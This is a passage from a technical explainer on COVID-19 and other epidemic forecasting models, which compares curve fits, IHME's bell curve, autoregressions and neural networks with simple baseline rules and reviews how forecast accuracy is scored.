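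A K of 38,000 makes no sense as the population in a transmission equation for a province of nearly 60 million people. The fitted K includes the effect of the lockdown, so it can forecast the final size only if the lockdown keeps working the same way.

### The sub-epidemic model

A single S-shaped curve has one peak. The sub-epidemic model can produce several, or one long plateau, because it treats the total as the sum of overlapping outbreaks, each with its own generalised logistic curve:

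dCᵢ/dt = r Aᵢ₋₁(t) Cᵢ^p (1 − Cᵢ/Kᵢ)

Kᵢ = K₀e^(−q(i−1))

The switch Aᵢ₋₁ is 0 until the previous outbreak passes the threshold C_thr, and 1 afterwards. The outbreaks have the same r and p, and each is smaller than the last by a constant factor. With K₀ = 1,000 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three would reach 1,000, 607 and 368 cases. The series ends with the first outbreak too small to reach the threshold. The forecast is the sum of all the curves, including those for outbreaks that have not begun.

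On 5 February, Roosa and colleagues had 15 daily counts from which to estimate the model's five parameters (r, p, K₀, q and C_thr). The model had the lowest mean squared error that day, 55,491 compared with about 70,000 for the other two curves, but it gave the least believable forecast, a first outbreak of 429,000 cases. Adding one more day of data reduced that figure by 80%.

A forecast can depend on whether the model allows for further outbreaks. In *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the same three models to data up to 13 February, this time fitting new cases. Zhejiang had reported 1,145 cases by then. The generalised logistic and Richards curves forecast totals of 1,181 and 1,186 for five days later, while the sub-epidemic model forecast 1,405. The first two cannot produce another wave after the count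 levels off. Roosa and colleagues advised readers to look to the sub-epidemic forecast, partly because they suspected that another change in case definition around 6 February had exaggerated the slowdown.

### IHME's bell curve for deaths

The University of Washington model of early 2020 came from its Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). It forecast deaths, which depend less on testing than case counts do, and converted them into demand for hospital beds. Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model, describes the "workhorse" as the cumulative Gaussian distribution. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, a study that adapted the approach, writes out the formula, which in standard notation is

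D(t) = (p/2)[1 + erf(α(t − β))]

D is cumulative deaths relative to population, p is its final level (not the exponent in the generalised logistic curve), β is the day daily deaths peak (not the transmission rate), and α sets how quickly they rise and fall. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The slope of D gives daily deaths, which follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−α²(t − β)²).

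Because the distance from the peak is squared, the curve gives the same number of deaths 20 days after the peak as 20 days before it. The decline is therefore always as fast as the rise, and half of all deaths come before the peak. If α is 0.08 and 1,000 people die on the peak day, the curve gives 527 deaths 10 days before and after the peak, 77 at 20 days and 3 at 30 days. A logistic curve with the same peak and the same fall over the first 10 days gives 128 at 20 days and 25 at 30 days. The Gaussian curve is thus optimistic even for a symmetric curve. The Cleveland Fed commentary points out that nobody can test the assumption of symmetry on a given epidemic until deaths have begun to fall.

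William Farr, a British statistician, assumed in 1840 that epidemics follow a bell curve, according to *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data*. In April 2020, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell warned of the "fallacy of Farr's law" in *Caution Warranted*, a critique of the IHME model. They argued that many curves fit early data and that real epidemics depart from a bell curve, for instance when authorities ease restrictions and a second wave follows.

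Early deaths in one American state determined p no better than early cases determine K. IHME therefore fitted many locations together in a mixed-effects model, which lets each place have its own parameters but pulls them towards a common pattern. It also made the timing of the peak depend on when social distancing began. For states with few deaths, much of the curve came from places where the epidemic was further along. In March 2020 hardly any place except Hubei had completed a curve, and Jewell and colleagues objected that restrictions there were stricter than elsewhere. IHME assumed that existing measures would stay in place and that the remaining ones would follow within 21 days.

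The forecasts still changed a great deal. Jewell and colleagues report that the forecast for New York rose from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. The second figure was within the first forecast's range of 5,167 to 26,444, but a hospital that planned for the central figure would have had to raise it by half in three days.

IHME changed the model in two ways but kept the bell curve. From 5 April it based the uncertainty ranges on the model's past errors, which it measured at each forecast horizon by refitting the model to shortened series. It also added together staggered copies of the fitted bell because, as Aravkin explains, many locations had shown wider or lopsided peaks. There were 13 copies, according to *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, with weights chosen to match the data. Larger weights on the later copies produce a broad peak or a slow decline. The sum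 still falls to zero after the last bell, so this model couldn't forecast a resurgence either.

According to Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, IHME used the curve fit alone for the United States until 29 April 2020. On 4 May it switched to a hybrid, in which the curve fit's output fed a second-stage SEIR model (SIR with a latent group, E, for people infected but not yet infectious). On 29 May it replaced the Gaussian in the first stage with a flexible curve relating cumulative deaths to cumulative cases, and kept the SEIR stage.

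IHME at first avoided SEIR models. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts its objection that these models assumed random mixing and ignored changes in behaviour, which led them to predict millions of American deaths. In a later IHME paper, *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) say that simple statistical models had sufficed while states were imposing restrictions. Once some states began to lift those restrictions, IHME needed a model that represented transmission directly.

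The new model's first forecast was 134,475 American deaths by early August, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890 (IHME, 2020). The March forecast had been about 81,000 deaths by July. The new equations account for only part of the increase, since IHME also expected 31 states to have eased their restrictions by 11 May.

### Autoregressive models

Autoregressive models forecast the next count from the last few counts, with weights estimated from past data. They don't assume an overall shape for the epidemic. Chen and colleagues' regression for β is an autoregression on three past days, applied to a rate instead of a count.

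SARIMA, the standard version, stands for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average. The autoregressive part is the weighted sum of recent values. "Integrated" means that the modeller replaces the counts with their day-to-day changes, forecasts the next change, and adds it to the latest count. The moving-average part corrects the forecast using recent forecast errors. The seasonal part applies the same operations to values one cycle apart, usually seven days for daily case counts.

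Suppose a forecaster on Monday evening wants Tuesday's new cases. Monday's count was 90, last Monday's was 100, and last Tuesday's was 140. A simple SARIMA model starts from last Tuesday and adds a fraction of the latest week-on-week change:

140 + 0.8 × (90 − 100) = 132

The 0.8 is the fitted weight. A model without the seasonal part might forecast about 90, because it would treat the usual low count on Mondays as a fall in cases.

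The simplest models in the family need no fitting. Taking differences once and setting every weight to zero gives the no-change rule, under which the forecast for tomorrow is today's count. Taking differences twice, still with zero weights, gives the same-increase rule, under which the count changes tomorrow by as much as it did today.

For later days, the forecaster treats each earlier forecast as an observation. If new cases rose by 20 today and the weight on the latest change is 0.5, the model forecasts further rises of 10, 5 and 2.5, so the count soon levels off. With a weight of 1, the count would keep rising by 20 every day. The equation has no term for immunity or a lockdown, so the model can anticipate a peak only if the recent changes already point to one. While a new epidemic is still growing, the forecaster must also estimate the weights from a period that contains no decline.

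### Hu and colleagues' neural network

A neural network replaces the weighted sum with layers of weighted sums and passes each layer's results through a curved function, so the forecast no longer has to change in proportion to the inputs. *Artificial Intelligence Forecasting of Covid-19 in China* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, 2020), one of the three papers that Chen and colleagues criticise, uses a small network of this kind. The network takes eight consecutive days of new cases in one province, passes them through a layer of 32 units and then a layer of 4, and produces a single output, the forecast for the ninth day.

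Hu and colleagues call their model a modified autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Theirs keeps the narrow layer, which has 4 units, but learns to predict the next day's count instead. They also use this layer to group provinces with similar epidemics.

Before training, they divided each eight-day segment, and the count to be forecast, by the segment's mean. A province with 10 cases a day and one with 1,000 then give the same inputs if their curves have the same shape, so a single network can learn from all 34 provinces and regions. They drew 128 segments at random for training. They weighted recent segments more heavily in the squared error, with a weight of 1 for segments from the first 12 days, 2 for those from the next 12, and so on. They trained the network five times and averaged the forecasts.

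A fully connected network of this shape has 425 adjustable numbers, more than three for every training segment. With that many, it could match all its training data almost exactly, so its fit to past data is even weaker evidence than a logistic curve's.

To forecast the second day, Hu and colleagues drop the oldest input and add the first forecast in its place. From the ninth forecast day onwards, all eight inputs are forecasts. Any slight upward or downward bias then feeds back into later inputs. Using this method on data ending on 27 February, they forecast that cases in China would plateau at 83,401 on 20 April, provided that no second wave occurred. The scaling builds in that condition because each forecast is the network's output multiplied by the mean of the last eight days, so after eight days with no cases the forecast is zero and stays there.

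### Pretrained networks and simulated epidemics

Hu and colleagues had only a few weeks of data to train their network. Many current designs avoid this problem by training on other series first. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of series. A forecaster can then supply the history of a new series and obtain a forecast without re-estimating any parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

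*Chronos-2* (2026) applies a general-purpose model of this type to influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in Europe. The model receives only past incidence and forecasts several countries jointly, so a rise in one country can alter the forecast for another if incidence in the two has moved together in the past. Joint forecasting improved its results. Across a wider set of diseases, *EpiCastBench* (2026) found that pretrained models generally outperformed other methods, with exceptions such as chickenpox.

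A general model learns mostly from series unrelated to infection. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) argues that this isn't enough, because diseases differ in the stages people pass through. Its model, CAPE, learns instead from millions of simulated epidemics. The simulator combines 12 kinds of compartment, such as susceptible or infected, with more than 20 kinds of transition between them. CAPE learns a set of patterns associated with these compartments and, for a new disease, combines those that fit the observed series.

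In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) present a public collection of 500,000 simulated outbreaks covering a billion simulated days. A transmission model generates the infections in each simulation, with contacts, immunity and control measures varying from run to run. A second stage turns these true infections into the counts a health authority would see, with missing cases, reporting delays and daily scatter. A network trained on these pairs can learn how reported counts usually develop when reporting is imperfect. Dudley and colleagues report that Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on this collection, forecast 16 real diseases with high accuracy.

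The simulations still reflect their makers' choices. By default, the simulator discards outbreaks that die out immediately and runs again, so the collection contains too few of them. A forecasting model trained on it could overestimate the chance that a handful of cases will grow into an epidemic.

These networks fall between the two classes because transmission equations generate their training data, but the finished network predicts future counts from past counts without solving any such equations. It has no β that a modeller could halve to represent a lockdown. However, the simulations record the true reproduction number for every day, so a modeller could train a network to estimate it as a separate output, as Dudley and colleagues suggest.

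## Why one-day errors are small for almost any model

Papers on COVID-19 forecasting often highlight a small one-day error. Chen and colleagues report an error below 3% on almost every day. Liao, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *TW-SIR*, used seven countries to test an SIR variant that re-estimates its rates over a moving window, and they give 5% as the upper limit of its error. They call the error of Chen and colleagues "very small". The neural network of Hu and colleagues had an even lower error, averaging 1.07%.

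Each of these percentage errors is the gap between the forecast and the official count, divided by the official count. The averages below ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecaster with no model would also have made small errors on many of those days. For China in February 2020, anyone can use the published counts to calculate how small those errors would have been.

### The neural network and two simple rules

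Hu and colleagues print China's cumulative count for 18 to 27 February beside their network's one-day forecasts, but they do not compare the network with any other method. The last two columns below are new calculations that apply the no-change rule (repeat the latest count) and the same-increase rule (repeat the latest rise) to their printed counts. The network's forecast rise is its forecast minus the previous day's actual count.

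| Date | Actual count | Actual rise | Network's forecast rise | Network error | No-change error | Same-increase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb | 72,528 | – | – | −1.06% | – | – |
| 19 Feb | 74,280 | 1,752 | 1,477 | −0.37% | −2.36% | – |
| 20 Feb | 74,675 | 395 | 1,284 | 1.19% | −0.53% | 1.82% |
| 21 Feb | 75,569 | 894 | 2,010 | 1.48% | −1.18% | −0.66% |
| 22 Feb | 76,392 | 823 | 736 | −0.11% | −1.08% | 0.09% |
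| 23 Feb | 77,042 | 650 | 1,435 | 1.02% | −0.84% | 0.22% |
| 24 Feb | 77,262 | 220 | 2,795 | 3.33% | −0.28% | 0.56% |
| 25 Feb | 77,780 | 518 | 1,893 | 1.77% | −0.67% | −0.38% |
| 26 Feb | 78,191 | 411 | 177 | −0.30% | −0.53% | 0.14% |
| 27 Feb | 78,630 | 439 | 455 | 0.02% | −0.56% | −0.04% |

From 19 to 27 February, the network's mean error was 1.07%, slightly higher than the 0.89% for the no-change rule, which copies the previous day's total. The same-increase rule, which repeats the previous day's rise, needs two earlier counts, so its first forecast is for 20 February. From then on, its mean error was 0.49%, less than half the network's 1.15%.

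The network's worst forecast was 79,837 cases for 24 February, which was only 3.3% too high. But the count had been 77,042 the day before, so the forecast implied 2,795 new cases, nearly 13 times the actual increase of 220.

The same problem appears, to a lesser degree, on most of the other days. From 20 February, the network's forecast of the daily rise was wrong by 885 cases on average, while the rise itself averaged only 544. The no-change rule, which forecasts zero new cases every day, would have been closer. Repeating the previous day's rise would have been wrong by 370 cases on average, which is still a large error, although the same rule has an error of only 0.49% on the cumulative count.

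The network looks better further ahead. Its seven-day forecasts for 25, 26 and 27 February had an average error of 2.7%, compared with 5.6% for the no-change rule. This may be a real strength that a one-day test would not show. The 0.73% error that Hu and colleagues report for ten days ahead is less informative because it comes from a single forecast.

### Where the small percentages come from

One-day errors in cumulative forecasts are small partly because the total contains every earlier case, and the forecaster already knows those. Only the new cases are uncertain. If new cases make up a share s of the total, a relative error of e in the forecast of new cases becomes a relative error of s × e in the forecast of the total. On 27 February, new cases were 0.56% of the total in the table, so a forecast of twice the true number of new cases would have missed the total by 0.56%.

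This share shrinks as an epidemic continues. *Modeling and forecasting the spread tendency of the COVID-19 in China* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lists the official counts for every day from 10 January to 3 March. New cases made up 24% of the cumulative count on 28 January, 7% on 8 February, and less than 1% by the end of February. The no-change rule's error fell by the same amount, although the rule stayed the same. A model tested in late February will therefore seem more accurate than one tested in late January, even if its forecasts of new cases are worse.

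Accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because simple rules also do well on counts that reset each week. Counts from neighbouring days and weeks are similar because reporting delays smooth the curve and because contacts and immunity seldom change much overnight.

Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, tested this on weekly deaths in the United States. They compared simple rules with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combined forecasts from more than 65 research groups. From June 2020 to June 2021, the ensemble's one-week errors added up to 52,885 deaths, compared with 52,660 for the no-change rule and 49,925 for a smoothed version of the same-increase rule. With the data extended to January 2022, the ensemble moved ahead, with total errors of 84,870 deaths against 94,108 for the no-change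 rule, a modest advantage of about 10%.

Because the latest value predicts the next one so well, a model trained to minimise next-day errors may learn to do little more than copy it. This is easy to see in an autoregression, where the weight on the latest value comes out close to 1. A neural network can do the same without anyone noticing. Its forecasts then follow the data one day late, and a one-day lag is almost invisible on a graph whose axis runs to 80,000. Chen and colleagues describe their predicted curves as "extremely close to the measured curves", but for most of late February the measured curves shifted by a day would also fit that description. Plotting the forecast changes against the actual changes is a better check. The network of Hu and colleagues was not copying, because copying would have given a lower error.

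Finally, some published forecast errors come from days that the modeller had already used to fit the model. Hu and colleagues state that they fitted the network to data up to 27 February, the last day in their table, so the training data may have included some of the counts it later forecast. Errors on unseen days would probably have been larger. This makes the network look worse against the simple rules and also weakens its favourable result at seven days.

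The problem is less obvious in the SEIR model of Sun and colleagues. They fitted it to data up to 15 February and report an average forecasting error of 0.78% for the currently infected count from 16 February to 3 March. But they divided those weeks into stages and gave the model new parameters in each. The removal rate, the daily share of patients who recover or die, was 0.03 until 17 February, then 0.04, then 0.07, and 0.085 from 29 February. Nobody could have known the later values on 15 February. At the first rate, about 900 of the 30,004 people still infected on 2 March would have recovered or died the next day, but 2,690 did.

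### Three per cent as an error in growth

The time-dependent SIR model forecasts X, the number of people currently infected, which excludes patients once they recover. Accumulated cases therefore reduce its percentage error less than they would for a forecast of the cumulative count. A 3% error is still more serious than it sounds because of how the model produces its forecast.

Suppose that X actually grows at the daily rate g and the model forecasts the rate ĝ. The forecast is (1 + ĝ)X and the outcome is (1 + g)X, so the relative error is

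(ĝ − g)/(1 + g)

When growth is slow the denominator is close to 1, and the relative error of the forecast is roughly the error in the growth rate. An error of 3% means that the growth rate was wrong by about three percentage points. If the true rate is 5% a day, forecasts of 2% and 8% both pass a 3% test:

| Daily growth | One-day error | Doubling time | Growth over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
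| 2% (forecast) | −2.9% | 35 days | × 1.32 |
| 5% (true) | – | 14 days | × 1.98 |
| 8% (forecast) | +2.9% | 9 days | × 2.94 |

After two weeks, the low forecast is 33% below the true count and the high one is 48% above it. The range is wider at the 5% limit that Liao and colleagues give. With the same true growth, one acceptable forecast would keep the count almost constant, and another would double it in about a week.

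One-day tests don't show how an error in the growth rate compounds, because each test starts again from the newest official count. A model can overestimate daily growth by three percentage points every day for a month and never be more than about 3% wrong. A forecast for several weeks isn't updated with new counts, so the same error compounds. After h days, the ratio of forecast to outcome is the daily ratio raised to the power h, as long as the forecast and actual growth rates both stay constant.

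Near a peak, an error of three percentage points can turn a forecast of decline into one of growth. On 18 February, the number of currently infected people in China fell by 0.4%. A forecast within 3% that day could have been anything from a rise of 2.6% to a fall of 3.4%. If those daily rates had continued from that day's count of 57,805, there would have been about 83,000 patients on 3 March at the first rate and about 36,000 at the second. The actual number was 27,433, below both. Patients recovered faster and faster, so even the exact growth rate for 18 February would have predicted the following two weeks poorly.

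### The time-dependent SIR model against the same rules

Sun and colleagues' list gives the daily counts needed to run simple rules on the series that Chen and colleagues forecast. The same-growth rule, added here, forecasts that X will change tomorrow by the same percentage as today. This amounts to running the time-dependent SIR model with the latest value of β − γ and no regression. The scores for the three rules below are again new calculations. The two periods leave out 12 to 15 February, when the new case definition disrupted the counts.

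| Method | Mean error, 1–11 Feb | Days above 3% | Mean error, 16 Feb–2 Mar | Days above 3% | Forecast for 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.5% | 11 of 11 | 4.3% | 11 of 16 | 30,004 |
| Same increase | 1.7% | 1 of 11 | 0.9% | 0 of 16 | 27,356 |
| Same growth | 1.7% | 3 of 11 | 0.9% | 0 of 16 | 27,571 |
| Time-dependent SIR | not reported | 0 of 11 | not reported | 0 of 16 | 27,433 |

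From 16 February onwards, staying within 3% took no epidemiology. Two rules that a clerk could apply by hand managed it every day.

The first eleven days are more favourable to the model. The same-growth rule's error exceeded 3% on 5, 6 and 8 February, reaching at most 4.0%, and the same-increase rule's error exceeded 3% on 1 February, when it was 3.5%. Chen and colleagues report no such day for X. This suggests that their regression improved slightly on these rules while growth was slowing. Without their daily errors, we cannot tell whether the model's average error was below 1.7%.

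Even this small advantage depends on how Chen and colleagues trained the regression. They describe one training step but don't say whether they repeated it for each forecast day. Their training data begin around 27 January, and each training example needs the rates of three earlier days. If they retrained daily, they had at most one example from which to set the four coefficients for the 1 February forecast. If they trained once on the whole series, the early forecasts used later data, so their errors partly reflect how well the regression fit its training data.

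How good a model looks also depends on the benchmark. In early February X was growing by up to 22% a day, so the no-change rule had large errors and almost any model that followed the trend would have beaten it easily. The same rule was hard to beat on the cumulative counts of late February. A fair test uses the best simple rule for that series, which a modeller can find by trying several on earlier data.

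As shown earlier, the model's exact forecast of X for 3 March implied 44% too few new cases. A forecast that repeated the previous day's 125 new cases would have been only 5% too high, but one day isn't enough to show which method forecasts new cases better.

### Cumulative counts and false precision

Fitting a model to cumulative counts causes a separate problem, already mentioned for the Hubei curve fits, by making the model's parameters look more certain than they are. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, using simulated epidemics whose true parameters they knew. They used a transmission model that included chance to generate 500 data sets of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. Then they fitted a version without chance to each data set twice, once to the weekly new cases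 and once to the cumulative counts.

On average, both fits gave roughly the right reproduction number, but the fit to the running totals gave much narrower confidence intervals. Its 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

The standard fitting method assumes that the errors in different data points are unrelated. This is false for running totals, because a case missed in week 3 is missing from every later total. If the weekly errors are independent and equally large, the week 10 total contains all nine errors from the week 9 total plus one new one. The errors in the two totals then have a correlation of 0.95, so the second total adds very little evidence. Adding up the cases also smooths out the weekly scatter, so the method underestimates the noise in the reports.

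King and colleagues give another reason why the model without chance is overconfident. Real outbreaks can take different courses from the same starting point, and these courses diverge over time. A model that leaves out chance gives forecast ranges that widen too slowly as it looks further ahead. Its ranges for next week may look reasonable even though its ranges for two months ahead are far too narrow.

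King and colleagues also fitted a stochastic model to weekly Ebola cases from West Africa in 2014, which let them see where the model failed. For Guinea and Liberia, reported counts in neighbouring weeks were more alike than in nearly all of 500 simulations from the fitted model. They took this as a warning against treating those outbreaks as simple SEIR epidemics. A running total is smoother and would have made the mismatch much harder to notice. They advise modellers to fit new cases whenever possible and never the running total.

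Most models of the West Africa Ebola epidemic, especially the early ones, relied on cumulative national data, according to *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level*. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 published estimates of the basic reproduction number. The median confidence interval was about 85% narrower in the 11 models that used cumulative counts than in the five that used new cases. The models differed in other ways too, so the use of cumulative counts may not explain the whole gap, but the simulations show that it can produce a gap of this kind.

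### A next-day test that a model failed

Some models fail even the easy test of forecasting one day ahead. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked IHME's published forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths in each American state in *Learning as We Go*. Each forecast came with a 95% range, so deaths should have fallen outside it in about 5% of states on any day. Under the initial model, deaths fell outside the one-day-ahead range in 73% of states on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April.

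Marchant and colleagues' test was harder to pass than those above. They scored daily deaths instead of a cumulative total, in which earlier deaths make the percentage error smaller. They used forecasts that IHME had published before the deaths were reported, and they scored states separately, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel as they can in a national total. They also tested the stated uncertainty, which a percentage error does not measure.

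The form of the model probably also mattered. The simple rules and the time-dependent SIR model all start from the latest count, so their forecasts for the next day begin at a sensible level. IHME's bell curve had to fit the whole series and could miss the latest point. The errors are consistent with this explanation. In 25 states, deaths on 31 March were above the range forecast the day before. In those states, the errors of the one-day forecasts were almost the same as the errors of the forecasts made two days ahead (R² = 96%), so an extra day of data had hardly changed the curve. The ranges also became less reliable as the day approached. Those for 1 April contained the actual deaths in 43% of states when issued three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead.

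Some of the misses may reflect how states reported deaths. On Monday 30 March, 47% of states reported fewer deaths than their predicted range, and the next day 51% reported more. Delayed weekend reports could cause this reversal without any change in the epidemic. But a predicted range for reported deaths has to allow for irregular reporting, so the misses would still count as forecast failures.

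A next-day test can therefore show that a model starts from the wrong level, reacts too slowly to new data or understates its uncertainty. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, and counts in a model's favour only if the forecasts were made before the outcomes and beat the best simple rule on new cases or deaths. Even then, models can pass with growth rates that lead to very different epidemics two weeks later.

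A model can also pass because its ranges are too wide to be useful. The ranges from IHME's revised models contained the next day's deaths in 74% of states on 4 April, 84% on 13 April and every state on 17 April. Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts over that time, but the ranges had become much wider relative to the number of deaths expected at the peak. When a major revision in early May narrowed the ranges again, the share of states with deaths inside them fell to 45% one day ahead and 23% three days ahead, with most of the misses on the high side. Counting how often the outcome falls inside a range rewards wide ranges, so later comparisons use scores that penalise width as well as misses.

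## What comparisons over one to four weeks have found

In most comparisons over one to four weeks, statistical models forecast cases about as well as mechanistic ones, and many models of both kinds were less accurate than the no-change rule. The main exception comes from China in early 2020, where models that included the lockdown were more accurate than curves that did not. The weight such results deserve depends on how the researchers ran the test.

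### What makes a comparison fair

Forecasters should commit to their forecasts before the outcome is known, using the counts available at the time. Health authorities revise recent counts, so a modeller who tests a method a year later on corrected data has better information than forecasters had during the epidemic. That modeller also knows how the epidemic went and may choose settings that suit it.

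The models should also forecast the same dates. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) compared four-week forecasts of American cases. The most accurate model, from the company IQVIA, had a mean error of 5%, while the runner-up had 31%. But IQVIA stopped submitting forecasts after the second of four waves, and cases never changed direction in the period it forecast. The other models had to forecast peaks and new variants.

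A benchmark needs a range as well as a central value. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from research teams and worked with the CDC, used the no-change rule as its baseline and based the range on past week-to-week changes. Because the range is wide when counts have often jumped, this baseline is harder to beat than last week's count alone.

### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

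A probabilistic forecast gives many possible counts and says how likely each is. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far this distribution lies from the actual count y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the count will be x or lower. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below the actual count, y, and 1 otherwise, which is what F would be if the forecaster had known the count. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two over all values of x. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single number the score equals the absolute error.

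Forecast hubs usually collect a median and a few intervals instead of a full distribution. They use the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. Each interval has a lower end l, an upper end u and a stated coverage of 1 − α, so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Its own score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α for every case by which the outcome falls outside. The formula in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* combines K such intervals with the median m:

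WIS = [0.5 × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + 0.5)

Suppose that three forecasters all expect 1,000 cases. Two of them add an 80% interval, and the third gives only the number.

| Forecast | Score if 1,050 cases occur | Score if 1,200 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, interval 900 to 1,100 | 30 | 147 |
| 1,000, interval 700 to 1,300 | 57 | 107 |
| 1,000, no interval | 50 | 200 |

For the narrow interval and 1,200 cases, the interval score is 200 for width plus 10 × 100 for the miss, or 1,200. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 120, adding 100 for half the median's error gives 220, and dividing by 1.5 gives 147. The narrow interval scores better than the wide one only when the outcome is close to the median. Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

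### Why a log scale tests growth

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also scoring the logarithms of the counts. If a forecast starts from the latest count and looks t days ahead, the error in the logarithm is

|log ŷ − log y| = t × |r̂ − r|

where ŷ is the forecast count, and r̂ and r are the forecast and actual growth rates, averaged over the t days. The starting count cancels, which leaves the error in the growth rate multiplied by the horizon.

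If daily cases start at 1,000 and grow at a rate of 0.05 per day, they reach 2,014 after two weeks. A forecaster who expected a rate of 0.03 would predict 1,522, and one who expected 0.07 would predict 2,664. Both growth rates are off by 0.02, and both forecasts have an error of 0.28 on the log scale. On the ordinary scale, the low forecast misses by 492 cases and the high one by 650, so scoring on that scale penalizes underestimating the growth rate less than overestimating it by the same amount.

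When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the log scale, the models' rankings changed. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the downturn after a peak. Log scores also keep large countries and high peaks from dominating the average. Their drawback is that they penalize forecasting 20 cases when 10 occur as much as forecasting 20,000 when 10,000 occur, although the second error would matter more to a hospital.

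### Five models in six American states

Banholzer and colleagues tested whether knowledge of transmission improves short-term forecasts. They used daily new cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York from March 2020 to March 2021. For each of 51 Sundays, they fitted every model to the previous eight weeks and forecast the next two. They summed the daily forecasts by week and scored them with the CRPS on the log scale.

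The two mechanistic models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, both use the renewal equation. The three statistical models work on the logarithm of new cases per 100,000 people:

- SARIMA is the seasonal autoregression described earlier.
- Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool, fits a trend made of straight segments and adds a weekday pattern.
- A Gaussian process treats the series as a random curve in which nearby days have similar values. The version here combines a slow trend, short-term variation and a weekly cycle.

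These curve-fitting models use less knowledge of epidemics than the renewal equation does, but the difference is smaller than the terms "mechanistic" and "curve-fitting" imply. Prophet fits a straight line to the logarithms of the case counts and extends the latest growth rate. EpiEstim does nearly the same when it holds the reproduction number constant.

At one week the five models had similar scores. The Gaussian process had the best mean and median, and Prophet had the worst. At two weeks the order was much the same and the gaps were wider, though the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim could have been due to chance (p = 0.08 for each). The Gaussian process had the best score in all six states. The best and worst models were both statistical and the two mechanistic models ranked between them, so whether a model has a transmission equation does not explain the ranking.

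The Gaussian process had its largest advantage while cases were falling, because it predicted peaks and declines sooner. It probably did so because a Gaussian process of this kind drifts back towards its average level far from the data, which bends a steep rise downwards by default, and not because of anything to do with immunity or behaviour. It also tended to forecast too few cases, whereas EpiEstim tended to forecast too many.

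The models differed more in their prediction ranges. Those from EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet were too narrow. Those from EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process were wider and contained the outcome about as often as they should, although EpiNow2's were very wide at two weeks. In Arizona, most models overestimated the January 2021 peak two weeks ahead and did not predict the decline that followed.

Banholzer and colleagues also tested whether the models could warn of sharp rises, defined as increases of more than 25% in a week. They left out weeks with very few cases, and a quarter of the remaining observations were sharp rises. They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gave a higher probability of a sharp rise to a randomly chosen week that had one than to a randomly chosen week that did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

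| Model | AUC one week ahead | AUC two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 82% | 78% |
| Gaussian process | 79% | 74% |
| SARIMA | 77% | 70% |
| EpiEstim | 76% | 68% |
| EpiNow2 | 73% | 66% |

Prophet had the worst overall score but the best score on this measure. Its best-scoring version let the trend change most often. A trend that follows every recent turn would pick up a new wave early, but would also keep rising after cases had peaked. Health departments might reasonably choose different models depending on whether they want a warning or an estimate of how many beds they will need.

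The study is limited because Banholzer and colleagues made the forecasts after the fact, from counts as revised by January 2022. They also picked the best version of each model on the same data they used for the comparison, though they report that the choice of version made little difference. They included no simple benchmark, so the results rank the five models but can't show that any of them beat the no-change rule.

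### China, with and without the lockdown

Miyama and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They made seven-day forecasts of China's daily new cases from 1 February 2020, before reported cases peaked, from 5 February, around the peak, and from 9 February, after it. Two of their models were the Richards curve and the symmetric bell-shaped curve that approximates an SIR epidemic. The other two, an exponential model and an SIR model, let transmission change on 28 January, when the lockdown covered nearly all of Hubei. The table gives the root mean squared error in daily cases, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

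| Data up to | Richards curve | Bell curve | Exponential with lockdown | SIR with lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 15,362 | 1,858 | 1,585 | 1,604 |
| 5 February | 1,375 | 1,244 | 457 | 934 |
| 9 February | 968 | 1,549 | 823 | 627 |

The models that included a lockdown had smaller errors on all three dates. For the forecasts from 5 February, the error on the log scale was 0.18 for the exponential model and 0.73 for the Richards curve, which means they were typically off by factors of about 1.2 and 2.1.

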